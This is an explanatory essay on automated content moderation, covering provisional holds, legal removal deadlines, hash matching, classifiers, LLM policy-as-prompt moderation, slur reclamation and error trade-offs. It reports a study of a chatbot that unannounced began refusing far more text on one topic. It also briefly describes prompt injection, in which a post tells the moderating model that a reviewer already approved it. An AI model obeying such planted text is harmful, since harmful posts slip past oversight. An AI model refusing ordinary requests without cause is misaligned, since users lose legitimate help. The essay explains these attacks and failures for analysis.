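| Better predictions | Choosing a treatment for a patient | Not much, if people cannot follow the machine's reasons |
| A transparent process | Allocating scarce medical resources | People may overrule it, but doing so freely would undo the transparency |
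| Poor human judgement in the moment | Stopping an email written after a night of drinking | Sometimes a quick check by another person |
| Cost | Deciding which callers to a health hotline reach a person | People review samples |

For moderation, the contrast between speed and scale matters most. Conitzer sees no "inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be" when a machine decides because people would be too slow. When it decides because there are too many cases for people to handle, they can still check a sample and correct the system before small errors add up to a large one.

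Moderation often mixes the two. Suppose Facebook had put a legitimate news report on its list of forbidden videos after Christchurch, and a team had checked a sample of removals once a day. The software could have blocked that report thousands of times before the first check. Sampling also improves the system's average performance more than it helps any one user. It might reveal that the software often misjudges witness videos, but nobody will look at the man's video unless it is in the sample.

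On the other hand, removing a post is reversible, unlike a car crash. Conitzer's worry about unlimited damage therefore has less force for moderation than for cars or cyberattacks, at least when the platform corrects its mistake quickly.

Conitzer usefully lists cost as a separate reason. When a platform says that scale makes human review impossible, it often means that more review would be expensive. Cost can be a good reason too, but then someone has to weigh the money saved against the resulting errors, and the platform saves the money while its users suffer most of the errors.

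### Holding a post until someone checks it

How good an automated system's moderation decisions need to be depends partly on what the platform does with them. Measured accuracy varies considerably between tasks. Gillespie doubts that platforms should automate these decisions at all, because they are judgements of value and offence that often have no single right answer.

A *provisional hold* is a reversible measure, such as hiding a post or limiting its reach, that lasts until someone reviews the post. A platform needs less certainty to place a hold than to remove a post, and a simple model shows how much less.

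Suppose a post is harmful with probability p. It gets r views a minute, and if it is harmful, each view does an amount of harm h. If the post is harmless, holding it costs c a minute, because news arrives late or an audience drifts away. Leaving the post up for a minute therefore does an expected harm of p·r·h, and holding it for a minute has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c. Holding is better when

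p·r·h > (1 − p)·c

Let r be 100, h be 1 and c be 20. The condition becomes 100p > 20(1 − p), or p > 1/6. On these numbers, the platform should hold a post that has a one in five chance of being harmful, even though it is probably harmless.

If the reviewer takes t minutes to arrive, both sides of the inequality are multiplied by t, so t cancels out. Waiting a day instead of a minute puts much more at stake on both sides, but the break-even probability is still 1/6.

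In the model, urgency justifies only having the machine hold a post until a person can review it. This is a problem for the argument from speed, which uses urgency to show that the machine must make the final decision. If the reviewer judges correctly, a harmful post comes down whether the machine holds it or permanently removes it. Permanent removal therefore prevents no further harm, and it also deletes harmless posts that the reviewer would have restored.

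The case for letting automated systems make the final decision to remove a post must rest on something other than speed, most likely scale. If the queue is so long that no reviewer will ever reach the post, holding it for review has the same effect as removing it. A platform that cuts its review teams therefore weakens its best justification for acting fast.

The break-even probability depends heavily on the inputs. For a post that gets two views a minute, it is about 0.91, so the platform should usually leave the post up while it waits for review. The value of c, the harm from a minute's delay, matters as much, and choosing it is a moral judgement that someone makes in advance. For the video of soldiers firing on a crowd, c might be 1,000 instead of 20, because people nearby need to know where the shooting is. At 100 views a minute, the break-even probability is then also about 0.91. If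 the video's score of 0.88 were a true probability, which is doubtful, the platform should leave the video up with c at 1,000 but hide it with c at 20.

The model also assumes that views, harm and cost all arrive at a constant rate. Goldstein and colleagues' figures suggest that attention is heaviest at the start. So let the post get 100 views a minute for the first hour and five a minute after that, while the cost of holding it stays at 20. For a one-hour hold the break-even probability is still 1/6. Over 24 hours, though, a harmful post would do 12,900 units of harm and holding a harmless one would cost 28,800, so the break-even rises to about 0.69. The length of the wait no longer cancels out, and a hold that was reasonable at noon may be unreasonable by the evening. (This supposes that the early audience is lost and doesn't simply turn up when the hold ends.)

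If one person who sees a post in its first few minutes can set off a million copies, the earliest views lead to far more harm than later ones, and briefly holding the post back may be worthwhile even on weak evidence. This favours holds that start early and end unless a reviewer confirms them.

The right kind of hold also depends on the kind of harm. *Remove or Reduce* separates content that does harm even with little exposure from other harmful content. If a post gives a threatened person's home address, a single reader may be enough to do the damage, so the platform would have to hide the post completely rather than just limit its reach.

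### Deadlines set by law

Legislators create some of the time pressure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. According to eucrim, the EU reasons that such content is most harmful in the first hours after it appears. A platform receiving its first order gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure, except in emergencies, according to EU Monitor.

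The one-hour deadline is a reason to automate the removal of terrorist content, but not to let a machine judge what counts as terrorism. An official has already made that judgment when the platform receives the order, so the platform only needs someone on duty or software that can act on a valid order, and neither has to interpret anything. The order form, in the Malta Police Force's *Removal Order* (2026), also requires the platform to preserve what it removes for six months, or longer on request, so the footage still exists if the order was a mistake or the video turns out to be evidence.

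The US Take It Down Act leaves more to the platform, which has to decide whether a request is valid without any official having examined it. When someone reports an intimate image of themselves that was published without their consent, the platform must remove it within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*. A person can easily review one image and one signed statement in that time, so if platforms need software here, it is because of the number of requests.

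The Act also makes it safer for a platform in doubt to remove an image than to leave it up. The National Law Review explains that a platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image later proves not to have been covered. Missing the deadline, however, can lead to action by the regulator.

Lawmakers can choose not to set deadlines of this kind. Truong and colleagues describe earlier German and Austrian laws that gave platforms 24 hours for obviously illegal content and seven days for the rest. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar French law, partly because it left platforms no time to wait for a judge. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on how platforms handle content, requires them to act "expeditiously" but sets no fixed number of hours. A platform's claim that the law leaves it no time may therefore be a reason to change the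 law.

### Slowing the spread

Platforms create much of the remaining time pressure themselves by publishing posts instantly, letting large numbers of people broadcast live, and recommending what is new and popular. Goldstein and colleagues argue that nobody can assess moderation separately from the recommendation system that spreads the posts. They suggest studying ways to slow that spread.

After Christchurch, some people proposed a delay on Facebook Live, like the one TV stations sometimes use. Rosen replied that there were millions of live broadcasts a day, and that a delay would also hold up viewers' reports and therefore help from the emergency services. His objection is convincing in this case. A television delay works because someone is watching and can cut the broadcast. Facebook's software had missed the attack and, by the company's account, no viewer reported it, so a delay would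 probably have shown the same footage slightly later.

Facebook instead restricted who could use live video. Good Morning America reported that a single violation of Facebook's most serious rules would bar a user from live video for a set period, such as 30 days. This affects no other users, but it would have stopped the gunman only if Facebook had already caught him breaking one of those rules.

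Slowing the copies makes more sense than slowing the first broadcast. A platform can cap how many people or groups a user can forward a video to at once, ask users to confirm before they share, or stop recommending a post that is spreading unusually fast until a person has looked at it. None of these measures requires a machine to tell praise from mourning. A forwarding cap would slow the armed group's version and the witness's version alike, but its drawback is that it would also slow a flood warning.

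Neither Goldstein's team nor Truong's measured how well such steps work, but Truong and colleagues recommend making doubtful posts less visible until they can be properly assessed, and immediately removing only the obvious cases. In a 2021 decision quoted in *Remove or Reduce*, the Oversight Board similarly urged Facebook to try less restrictive measures before removal where possible.

The claim that nobody can acceptably slow the spread of a post seems the weakest part of the argument for automating social media moderation. If sharing were slower, platforms would lose some engagement and users some convenience. That seems a modest loss if it gives a reviewer time to watch a post that is gaining a hundred thousand views an hour.

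### Whether platforms have to be so large

Slowing posts down does not reduce their number. In a later article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie notes that the size of platforms like Facebook and YouTube makes automation seem desirable and even inevitable, but he writes that even if it worked, "it is not clear that we should" automate moderation.

A further objection is that the scale is itself a choice. In 2009, Gillespie recounts, 150 of Facebook's 850 employees handled moderation, more than one in six. As the company grew, it turned to large numbers of outside workers who spent seconds on each complaint. Nobody forced it to take on users faster than it could look after them. On this view, a company that cites scale as a reason to automate is citing a problem it created. Members of smaller communities also often knew one another and the person who ran the site,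 and they could argue over hard cases together, which isn't possible on large platforms.

But small platforms have drawbacks too. Facebook believes that the Christchurch video began to circulate widely from the link on 8chan, which was far smaller than Facebook. A small community can also agree to tolerate material that outsiders find monstrous. Splitting one large platform into a hundred small ones would not reduce the number of posts. Each platform would need its own reviewers for every language its members use, and someone on duty in case a one-hour removal order arrives at night. Platforms can share some of this work. After the attack, Facebook passed more than 800 versions of the video to other companies through a shared industry database. It had found those versions partly because it was large enough to see so many copies.

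The objection is stronger as a criticism of how platforms grew than as advice about today's posts, which need some decision no matter who is to blame for their number. But it does mean that a company that chose to grow this large can't use its size as an excuse for not paying for reviewers.

### Sparing the reviewers

Automation can also spare people from watching killings and abuse, which would be a reason to use it even if posts were few and could wait. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that reviewing such material harms reviewers' mental health. When Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video, it also spared people from watching the same murders repeatedly.

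Automation can spare moderators from watching violent footage. This reason for using it is strongest when software repeats a judgement that someone has already made. It is weaker when the footage, such as a video of a shooting, is new and its meaning is disputed, because someone may have to watch it to tell testimony from propaganda. Platforms could still make that work less harmful by blurring the picture until the reviewer needs to see it, muting the sound or limiting how long anyone spends on such material.

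Automation can also shift the harm of seeing graphic footage from reviewers to ordinary users. If software lets through more of this footage than reviewers would have, users will see it without training or warning, and some of them will be children or relatives of the dead.

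## How a judgement of harm becomes a score

A program can look for harmful posts only after someone has defined what counts as harmful. Platforms do this by replacing harm with categories that a person can mark on a form and a program can learn to predict. These categories never quite match the idea of harm, and the mismatch causes many wrong removals.

### Harm, offence, wrong and risk

A post *harms* someone if it leaves her worse off, in something that matters to her life, than she would have been without it. She might lose her safety, job or reputation. Philosophers argue about the details, such as whether a post that gets a woman fired harms her if her employer was about to fire her anyway, but this definition is close enough for moderation.

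*Offence* is the shock, disgust or anger that a post causes, and it usually passes. A photograph of a dead child in a bombed street shocks nearly everyone who sees it. It may also harm a few of them, such as relatives who learn of the death from their feeds. But a platform that removes the photograph to spare everyone else the shock may harm the people who needed the world to know about the bombing.

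To *wrong* someone is to treat her in a way she can justly complain about, even if it leaves her no worse off. Suppose a stranger sends a woman a racial slur. She shrugs it off, so he has hardly harmed her, but he has wronged her. She then posts a screenshot of his message to show what she puts up with. Her post contains the same word but wrongs nobody. If the platform bans the word outright, her post is still a *rule violation*, meaning only that it falls under the text of a rule. Any rule short enough to use will cover some posts that neither harm nor wrong anyone.

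*Risk* is the chance of a harm that hasn't happened yet. It depends on who reads a post. A post explaining which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may be accurate, and most readers will use it to avoid the gas. The same text is much more dangerous as a reply to someone who has just written that he wants to die.

Platforms often put several of these under one rule. Facebook's nudity rule, quoted in the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, gave two reasons for the ban. One was offence, because some people "may be sensitive to this type of content". The other was to stop people sharing sexual images of children or non-consenting adults, which do serious harm. A program trained to detect nudity cannot determine which reason, if either, applies to a picture.

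### From a value to a number

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". A classifier removed the post, even though the rule it was enforcing explicitly allowed such pictures.

The rule began as a set of values. Facebook called "Voice" its paramount value and allowed "Safety" and "Privacy", among others, to limit it. Values like these conflict, so a company needs a *written policy* to settle the common conflicts in advance. The nudity policy banned uncovered female nipples but made exceptions for health, explicitly including breast cancer awareness. A policy gives the result of weighing the values but usually doesn't state how much weight each one received, so a reader can't work out from it how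 to decide a new kind of case.

Policies also grow long as companies add exceptions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, and 26,298 in Meta's. A reviewer with a few seconds per post cannot consult a document of that length, so companies write *guidelines* that turn the policy into signs to look for. A guideline might tell reviewers to treat a pink ribbon or a hospital's name as evidence of a health campaign. Guidelines make reviewers faster and more consistent, but they may leave out the reason for an exception, which a reviewer needs to know when a campaign uses neither sign.

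The reviewer then gives the post a *label*, which may be just a tick. If she allows a photograph because it concerns breast cancer, her tick can be identical to the one she gives a picture of a beach. The tick doesn't record her reason or how close she came to deciding the other way.

Engineers train a *model* on thousands of such labels. The model can use only the information they give it and the patterns that help it reproduce the labels. The classifier in the Brazilian case had learned to find nudity in photographs. Facebook's systems failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left of the picture.

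Finally, the model condenses the post into a *score*. Meta (2022) explains that one model makes the prediction and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers. If the second system receives only a high score for nudity, it cannot take into account that the nudity was medical.

Five of the photographs did show what the rule described, so the classifier would have passed any test that checked only for nudity. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case and well after the campaign was over. The company argued that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine had made the mistake. The Board replied that when removal is fully automatic, the policy is in effect embedded in the code. That seems right, because if the software cannot apply an exception, users don't really have it, at least until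 a person looks at their post. The mistake also affected mainly women, because the rule treated male and female nipples differently.

Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in July 2021 the company improved how Instagram recognises text about breast cancer. As a result, over 30 days in early 2023, 2,500 more posts went to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically. The company had set the software to flag posts to which the exception might apply and left people to decide whether it did, so the fix works only while reviewers are available.

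### When labellers disagree

A model trained on labels can at best learn what its labellers thought, and labellers often disagree. Suppose three of five labellers call a post hateful and two don't. The company records "hateful" and discards the two dissenting votes. If the labellers split three to two on every post in a test, a model that always matched the majority would score 100%, but it would match a randomly chosen labeller only 60% of the time.

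Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters because harmful posts are rare. Two people who each flagged 3% of posts at random would agree on about 94% of them, but their kappa would be zero.

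Majumdar's team collected 4,000 Bluesky posts, and two of the researchers independently labelled every one. They agreed closely (kappa 0.81), and a third researcher settled the remaining disagreements. Later, two of the researchers reviewed posts on which two AI models had disagreed and judged which model had decided better. Their agreement was much lower (kappa 0.27). For example, one model labelled a post that crudely mocked Christ as intolerance, and the other labelled it as rudeness. One researcher accepted both labels, and the other preferred "intolerance".

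The two tasks differed, so their kappas aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect such a drop if people agree on the easy posts and disagree on the ones that also divide the models. Platforms most need reliable labels for those divisive posts, and a high average agreement calculated mostly from easy posts gives little assurance that their labels are reliable.

### How a fingerprint works

Hash matching only has to recognise copies, so it needs no labels for new posts. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach distinguish two kinds of hash. A *cryptographic hash* changes completely if a single pixel changes. This helps security engineers detect tampering, but it would let a user avoid a match by adding a thin border to a picture. Platforms therefore use *perceptual hashes*, which stay similar when pictures look similar.

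A very simple perceptual hash works as follows. The program shrinks the picture to a small grid, turns it grey and measures the brightness of each square. It then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. Take a grid of nine squares:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 60 |
| 180 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 110 | 220 |

The average is 120, so reading along the rows gives the hash 110100001. If someone brightens the whole picture by 20, the average rises by 20 too, and the hash stays the same. If someone stamps a white logo on the bottom middle square and raises it from 110 to 155, the average becomes 125 and the hash becomes 110100011.

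To compare two hashes, the program counts the positions at which they differ. The copy with the logo differs from the original at one position, while an unrelated picture would typically differ at four or five of the nine. The company chooses how many differences still count as a match. Real systems also compare short codes, but their codes are much longer than this one and use more robust features, such as corners and shapes in an image or the frequencies in a soundtrack over time. The comparison takes so little computation that it can run on every upload.

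The program computes the hash from the picture alone, without assessing its meaning or using the caption, the account or the reason for posting. It can therefore block the witness's own upload if the picture matches the armed group's version on the forbidden list.

A small edit can also change an image's meaning while barely changing its hash. Meta gives the example of three nearly identical images. The first carries a false headline about public health, and the second is a screenshot of the first. The third changes two words, which makes the headline true. A strict match would miss the screenshot, while a loose one would remove the accurate image along with the false ones.

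The tolerance for small changes creates another problem. Gorwa and colleagues describe how a malicious user could alter a forbidden image until its hash matched that of something harmless, such as the Coca-Cola logo. If the platform then added the altered image to its list, it would start blocking the logo.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier has to label posts that nobody has judged before. Early filters looked for banned words, and a crude one would block "association" because it starts with "ass". Later systems learned from labelled examples which words tend to go with which label.

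One of the simplest treats a post as a bag of words and ignores their order. Each word i has a weight wᵢ, and the program computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σwᵢ))

where the sum runs over the words in the post and b is a constant. The formula turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the program scores each example, compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over thousands of examples.

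Suppose the word "gay" appeared in the training examples mostly in insults. It might end up with a weight of 2, while "proud" gets −0.5, "dad" gets 0 and b is −2. The post "proud dad" then scores 0.08 and "proud gay dad" scores 0.38. The program learned to link "gay" with hate from those examples, without anyone writing a rule about gay fathers, and would do so even if every label were correct.

Modern classifiers use neural networks, which account for word order and represent words with similar meanings by similar numbers. They can learn that "not disgusting" differs from "disgusting". But they too learn whatever patterns help them reproduce the labels, including accidental ones.

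Perspective, the best-known public classifier of this type, is due to close. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to score comments for toxicity, and publishers and platforms use it to help moderate discussions. Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. The closure also affects research, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, 2026) draws lessons from it for how researchers measure language online and evaluate LLMs.

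Perspective's scores depend heavily on the question its labellers were asked. Discourse, which makes forum software, quotes Perspective's definition of a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make you leave a discussion". This definition is closer to offence than to harm, so a polite comment giving a frightened woman's home address might well score low. Perspective's first version was also trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteer editors argue about articles, and paid workers on a crowdsourcing site labelled the comments. Football fans and teenagers insult each other differently from these editors, sometimes out of affection.

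### Giving the policy to the model

To change the rule a classifier applies, a platform generally has to collect new labels and train the classifier again. In *policy-as-prompt* moderation, the platform instead puts its written policy and the post into the prompt, the text that an LLM receives, and asks the LLM whether the post breaks the policy.

Some systems turn the answer into a score. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, works out how strongly it leans towards "Yes" and towards "No" as the next word. If those strengths are z(yes) and z(no), then

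P(yes) = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

With strengths of 2 and 0, P(yes) is 0.88. A classifier gave the man's video the same score earlier, but the two scores measure different things. This 0.88 is the probability the model assigns to the word "yes". It can be read as the share of such posts that break the rule only if someone has checked the model's scores against real decisions and found that they match.

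OpenAI released two models for this kind of work in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), anyone may download, modify and use them, and they interpret whatever policy a developer supplies when they read a post. They also write out their reasoning, which a moderator can inspect. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes them as text-only, so neither could assess the shooting video until someone or something had described it in words.

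Small platforms without machine learning teams stand to gain the most from this. They no longer need thousands of labelled posts, and they don't always have to write their own policies, since OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) includes ready-made ones for protecting teenagers. But OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The new models suit platforms that care more about flexibility and explanation than about speed.

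In September 2026, Majumdar's team tested how well a written policy steers a model, using four sets of 1,000 of their Bluesky posts. The sets were a random sample, posts that Bluesky had flagged, unflagged posts that closely resembled the flagged ones, and posts from verified organisations, where violations should be rare. The researchers gave models the names and descriptions of the labels, and then added the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules, or both.

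The detailed rules helped most. They roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. (F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of harmful posts that the system finds, and is low if either is low.) Models given only the name and a short description of each kind of harm flagged far too many posts.

With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts. It found two thirds of the harmful posts, and a little over half of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it found only about one harmful post in eight, though it never flagged a harmless one. Bluesky may prefer to be cautious about flagging posts. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so these scores are based on fewer than 30 harmful posts. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, and no professional moderator checked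 the labels.

The team then swapped the rules for examples of posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemini did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59. But examples take much more computation because the model has to process all of them, including pictures, for every new post. They made the open models more than six times slower.

In October, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) found a much larger benefit from examples in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They gave a model called Jev about 3,300 sentences and asked which of 41 rules in Facebook's hate speech policy each one broke, if any. Jev answered correctly 29.4% of the time with only the written rules, and 51.6% of the time when it also saw the five most similar past decisions. Majumdar's scores concerned whether a post was safe, while Jev had to pick the exact rule. Precedents are probably most useful for telling similar rules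 apart, which would help reconcile the two results.

### What a prompt cannot settle

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argued in July that a written policy controls a model less firmly than it seems to. Their paper reports no experiment of its own. One of their points, about what they call prompt stacks, is that the company that made the model has usually given it instructions that take priority over the platform's. Suppose a support forum's policy allows frank talk about self-harm. If the model's maker has told it to treat all such talk as dangerous, the model may follow that instruction instead of the forum's rule, and the forum may never learn why.

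Users can interfere with the instructions too. In a *prompt injection*, a post contains text addressed to the model, such as a line claiming that a reviewer has already approved the post. A human moderator would dismiss this line, but a model receives the policy and the post as one stretch of text and may treat the line as an instruction.

The model can also change while the policy stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce encyclopedia text on 421 topics and recorded when they refused. In August 2025, one OpenAI model began refusing far more text about Israel, although the company had announced no change. Refusing a request is different from moderating a post, but a platform's moderation decisions could change in the same way if it rents its model.

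Neumann and colleagues also worry about the people who used to apply the rules. Moderators argue about borderline posts, and those arguments shape the policy. If a community's volunteers hand the work to a model, they may lose the knowledge they gained from doing it and start rewording their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberation. That seems too strict for spam, which few communities need to deliberate about, but more persuasive for rules about insults and jokes, whose meaning depends on the people using them.

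### Reclaimed slurs, dialects and other languages

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it with pride or affection, which nearly reverses its meaning. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how automated systems handle posts containing such slurs. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Four general-purpose LLMs, four moderation systems and Perspective then had to classify the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory.

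The systems' agreement with the communities was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 over all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, both with extra help. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

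Some of this is unfair to the systems. WildGuard was designed to check conversations with chatbots, and several of the models were old by November 2026, so newer ones may do better. The community members also judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group. A platform often doesn't know whether the author does, and sometimes nobody could tell from the post alone.

The extra help was a set of definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which improved some models and made others worse. The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations, which began to repeat words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", regardless of what the model decided. This matters when supervising an LLM by reading its explanations, because they can use the policy's terms without the model applying the policy any better.

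ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in its scores, which would also let more real abuse through. This explanation may slightly understate the improvement. On average, scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model separated the two a little better.

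The n-word results fit earlier research, cited by Chance and Chang, in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity, even in harmless posts. Dialect can affect a score in the same way as the words in "proud gay dad". If labellers often misjudge a way of speaking, or if it appears in the training examples mainly in quarrels, the classifier will give higher scores to posts by everyone who speaks that way.

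For other languages, a shortage of examples and of people who can label them makes the problem worse. Dai and colleagues cite research on Myanmar linking Facebook's failure to remove posts inciting violence against the Rohingya to its low spending on moderating languages with fewer users. When Facebook later improved its classifiers for Burmese hate speech, removals based on automated flags rose by 39% in six months, according to Gorwa and colleagues. That suggests the earlier versions had missed many posts, although the figure doesn't show how many of the extra removals were correct.

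LLMs learn from text in many languages, so they should narrow the gap, but it is not clear by how much. Neumann and colleagues still list weaker performance outside English among the reasons why platforms don't yet widely let LLMs moderate on their own. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in several languages, but only as a chatbot, and the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* notes that this does not directly measure how well it classifies posts under a policy. A model may converse fluently in Amharic and still miss an insult that an Ethiopian reader would catch. So even if Meta's new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, as it claims, they may not moderate equally well in all of them.

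### Why cheap models go first

Platforms could avoid some of these mistakes by giving every post to their most capable model, but this would be expensive. Majumdar's team paid up to $49 to have Gemini judge 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, checking the 42.2 billion videos that TikTok's users published in one quarter would cost over $500 million, and most videos take more work to judge than a short post with a picture. A company running its own model would pay much less, but it would still be wasteful to have a large model reason about millions of plainly harmless videos.

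Platforms first run the cheapest checks, hash matching and a small classifier, and send only the posts that remain in doubt to an LLM or a person. This saves more money when the classifier can settle more posts, but it is safe only if the classifier's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, on 3,689 of Majumdar's Bluesky posts. Both belong to a new type of model that takes instructions as an LLM does but returns a choice and a confidence value instead of a written answer. Since they handle only text, another model first described the pictures. When given similar past decisions, Jev classified 86.7% of the posts correctly. Its confidence value was at least 0.8 for 71.9% of the posts, and it classified 94.3% of those correctly.

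Jev was therefore correct on only two thirds of the posts where it had low confidence. Those posts contained about 340 of its roughly 490 mistakes, so a slower model could have caught most of the errors by processing little more than a quarter of all posts. Laya would have been a poor choice for Jev's role because it had high confidence on 19.2% of the posts and was correct on 63.4% of those, slightly below its accuracy over all posts.

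Even with Jev, about 150 mistakes were made with high confidence, and these would not be passed to a slower model, because this kind of system passes on only the posts that the first model classifies with low confidence. A nudity classifier may have flagged the picture from Brazil with high confidence, since the nipples were plainly visible. A classifier trained mostly on insulting uses of a slur can be just as confident when the slur is reclaimed. An LLM might have classified either post correctly, but it would have received the post only if the first classifier's confidence had been low.

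## Errors at scale and the choice between them

A better moderation system can reduce both false positives and false negatives. But with any given system, reducing one usually increases the other, so someone at the company has to decide which mistakes to make.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

The *base rate* is the share of all posts that really break a rule. *Recall* is the share of those violating posts that the system catches, and *precision* is the share of the system's removals that were correct:

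precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of true positives, which are violating posts that the system removes. FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

Suppose users publish a billion posts, of which one million (0.1%) break the rules. The system removes 90% of those, or 900,000, and wrongly removes 0.1% of the other 999 million, or 999,000. More than half of its removals are therefore mistakes, for a precision of about 47%, even though it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts.

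The system also makes the right decision on 99.89% of posts, but a system that never removed anything would be right on 99.9% of them.

Precision is so low here because violations are rare. If r is recall, f is the share of permitted posts that the system wrongly removes, and b is the base rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The table keeps r at 90% and f at 0.1% and changes only the base rate.

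| Base rate | Posts removed rightly, per billion | Posts removed wrongly, per billion | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000,000 | 900,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 999,900 | 8% |

The same classifier can have high precision against spam, which is common, and low precision against something as rare as recruiting videos for armed groups. A company that tests a classifier on a collection in which half the posts are harmful will measure a higher precision than it will get in use.

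### What happens when the threshold moves

Violating posts tend to get higher scores than permitted ones, but the scores overlap. The man's video of the soldiers scored 0.88, and some real propaganda presumably scores 0.88 too. No threshold can separate posts with the same score. The next table shows invented results for three thresholds, using the same billion posts, of which one million are violating.

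| Threshold for removal | Violating posts removed | Violating posts missed | Permitted posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 99,900 | 86% |
| 0.85 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 970,000 | 30,000 | 4,995,000 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 catches another 300,000 violating posts. It also removes another 899,100 permitted posts, about three for each extra violation caught, including the man's video. Lowering it further to 0.70 removes about 57 more permitted posts for each extra violation caught.

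Whether a three-for-one trade-off is acceptable depends on what the posts contain. Most people would accept it if the violating posts were images of child abuse and the permitted ones were holiday photographs, but hardly anyone would if the violating posts were crude insults and the permitted ones were reports of a massacre.

The average precision at a threshold conceals this exchange rate. At 0.85 the system is right about 47% of its removals, but it is right about only 25% of those that score between 0.85 and 0.95. A company that is thinking of lowering its threshold should look at the posts in that band, and ask whether a one in four chance of a violation is enough to justify removal. (For a provisional hold, which does less damage if it is mistaken, the break-even probability can be lower.)

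### Reading Meta's figures

Meta reported that users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. It reported removing less than 1% of all this content, and removing less than 0.1% of all this content incorrectly. The operator of the invented system could truthfully report the same figure for incorrect removals, even though most of its removals are wrong.

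Meta's own record is much better than that. In the same report, Meta published its precision for the first time, giving more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91% and 92%, respectively, at the end of June 2026. These figures are consistent with a much lower error rate across all posts. If a platform removes ten posts in every thousand and one of the ten is a mistake, it has wrongly removed 0.1% of all posts and 10% of those it took down. The second percentage is more useful to someone whose post has been removed.

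The absolute numbers are large either way. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale's article for the conservative site The Post Millennial, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates its percentages. Staff take a sample of the posts that Meta acted on and label each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label a post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta gives a range to account for sampling error. It acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions.

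Sampling can't remove errors that the labellers share with the original system. If Meta's guidelines lead reviewers to mistake a satirical song for propaganda, the labellers checking the sample may make the same mistake and record the removal as correct.

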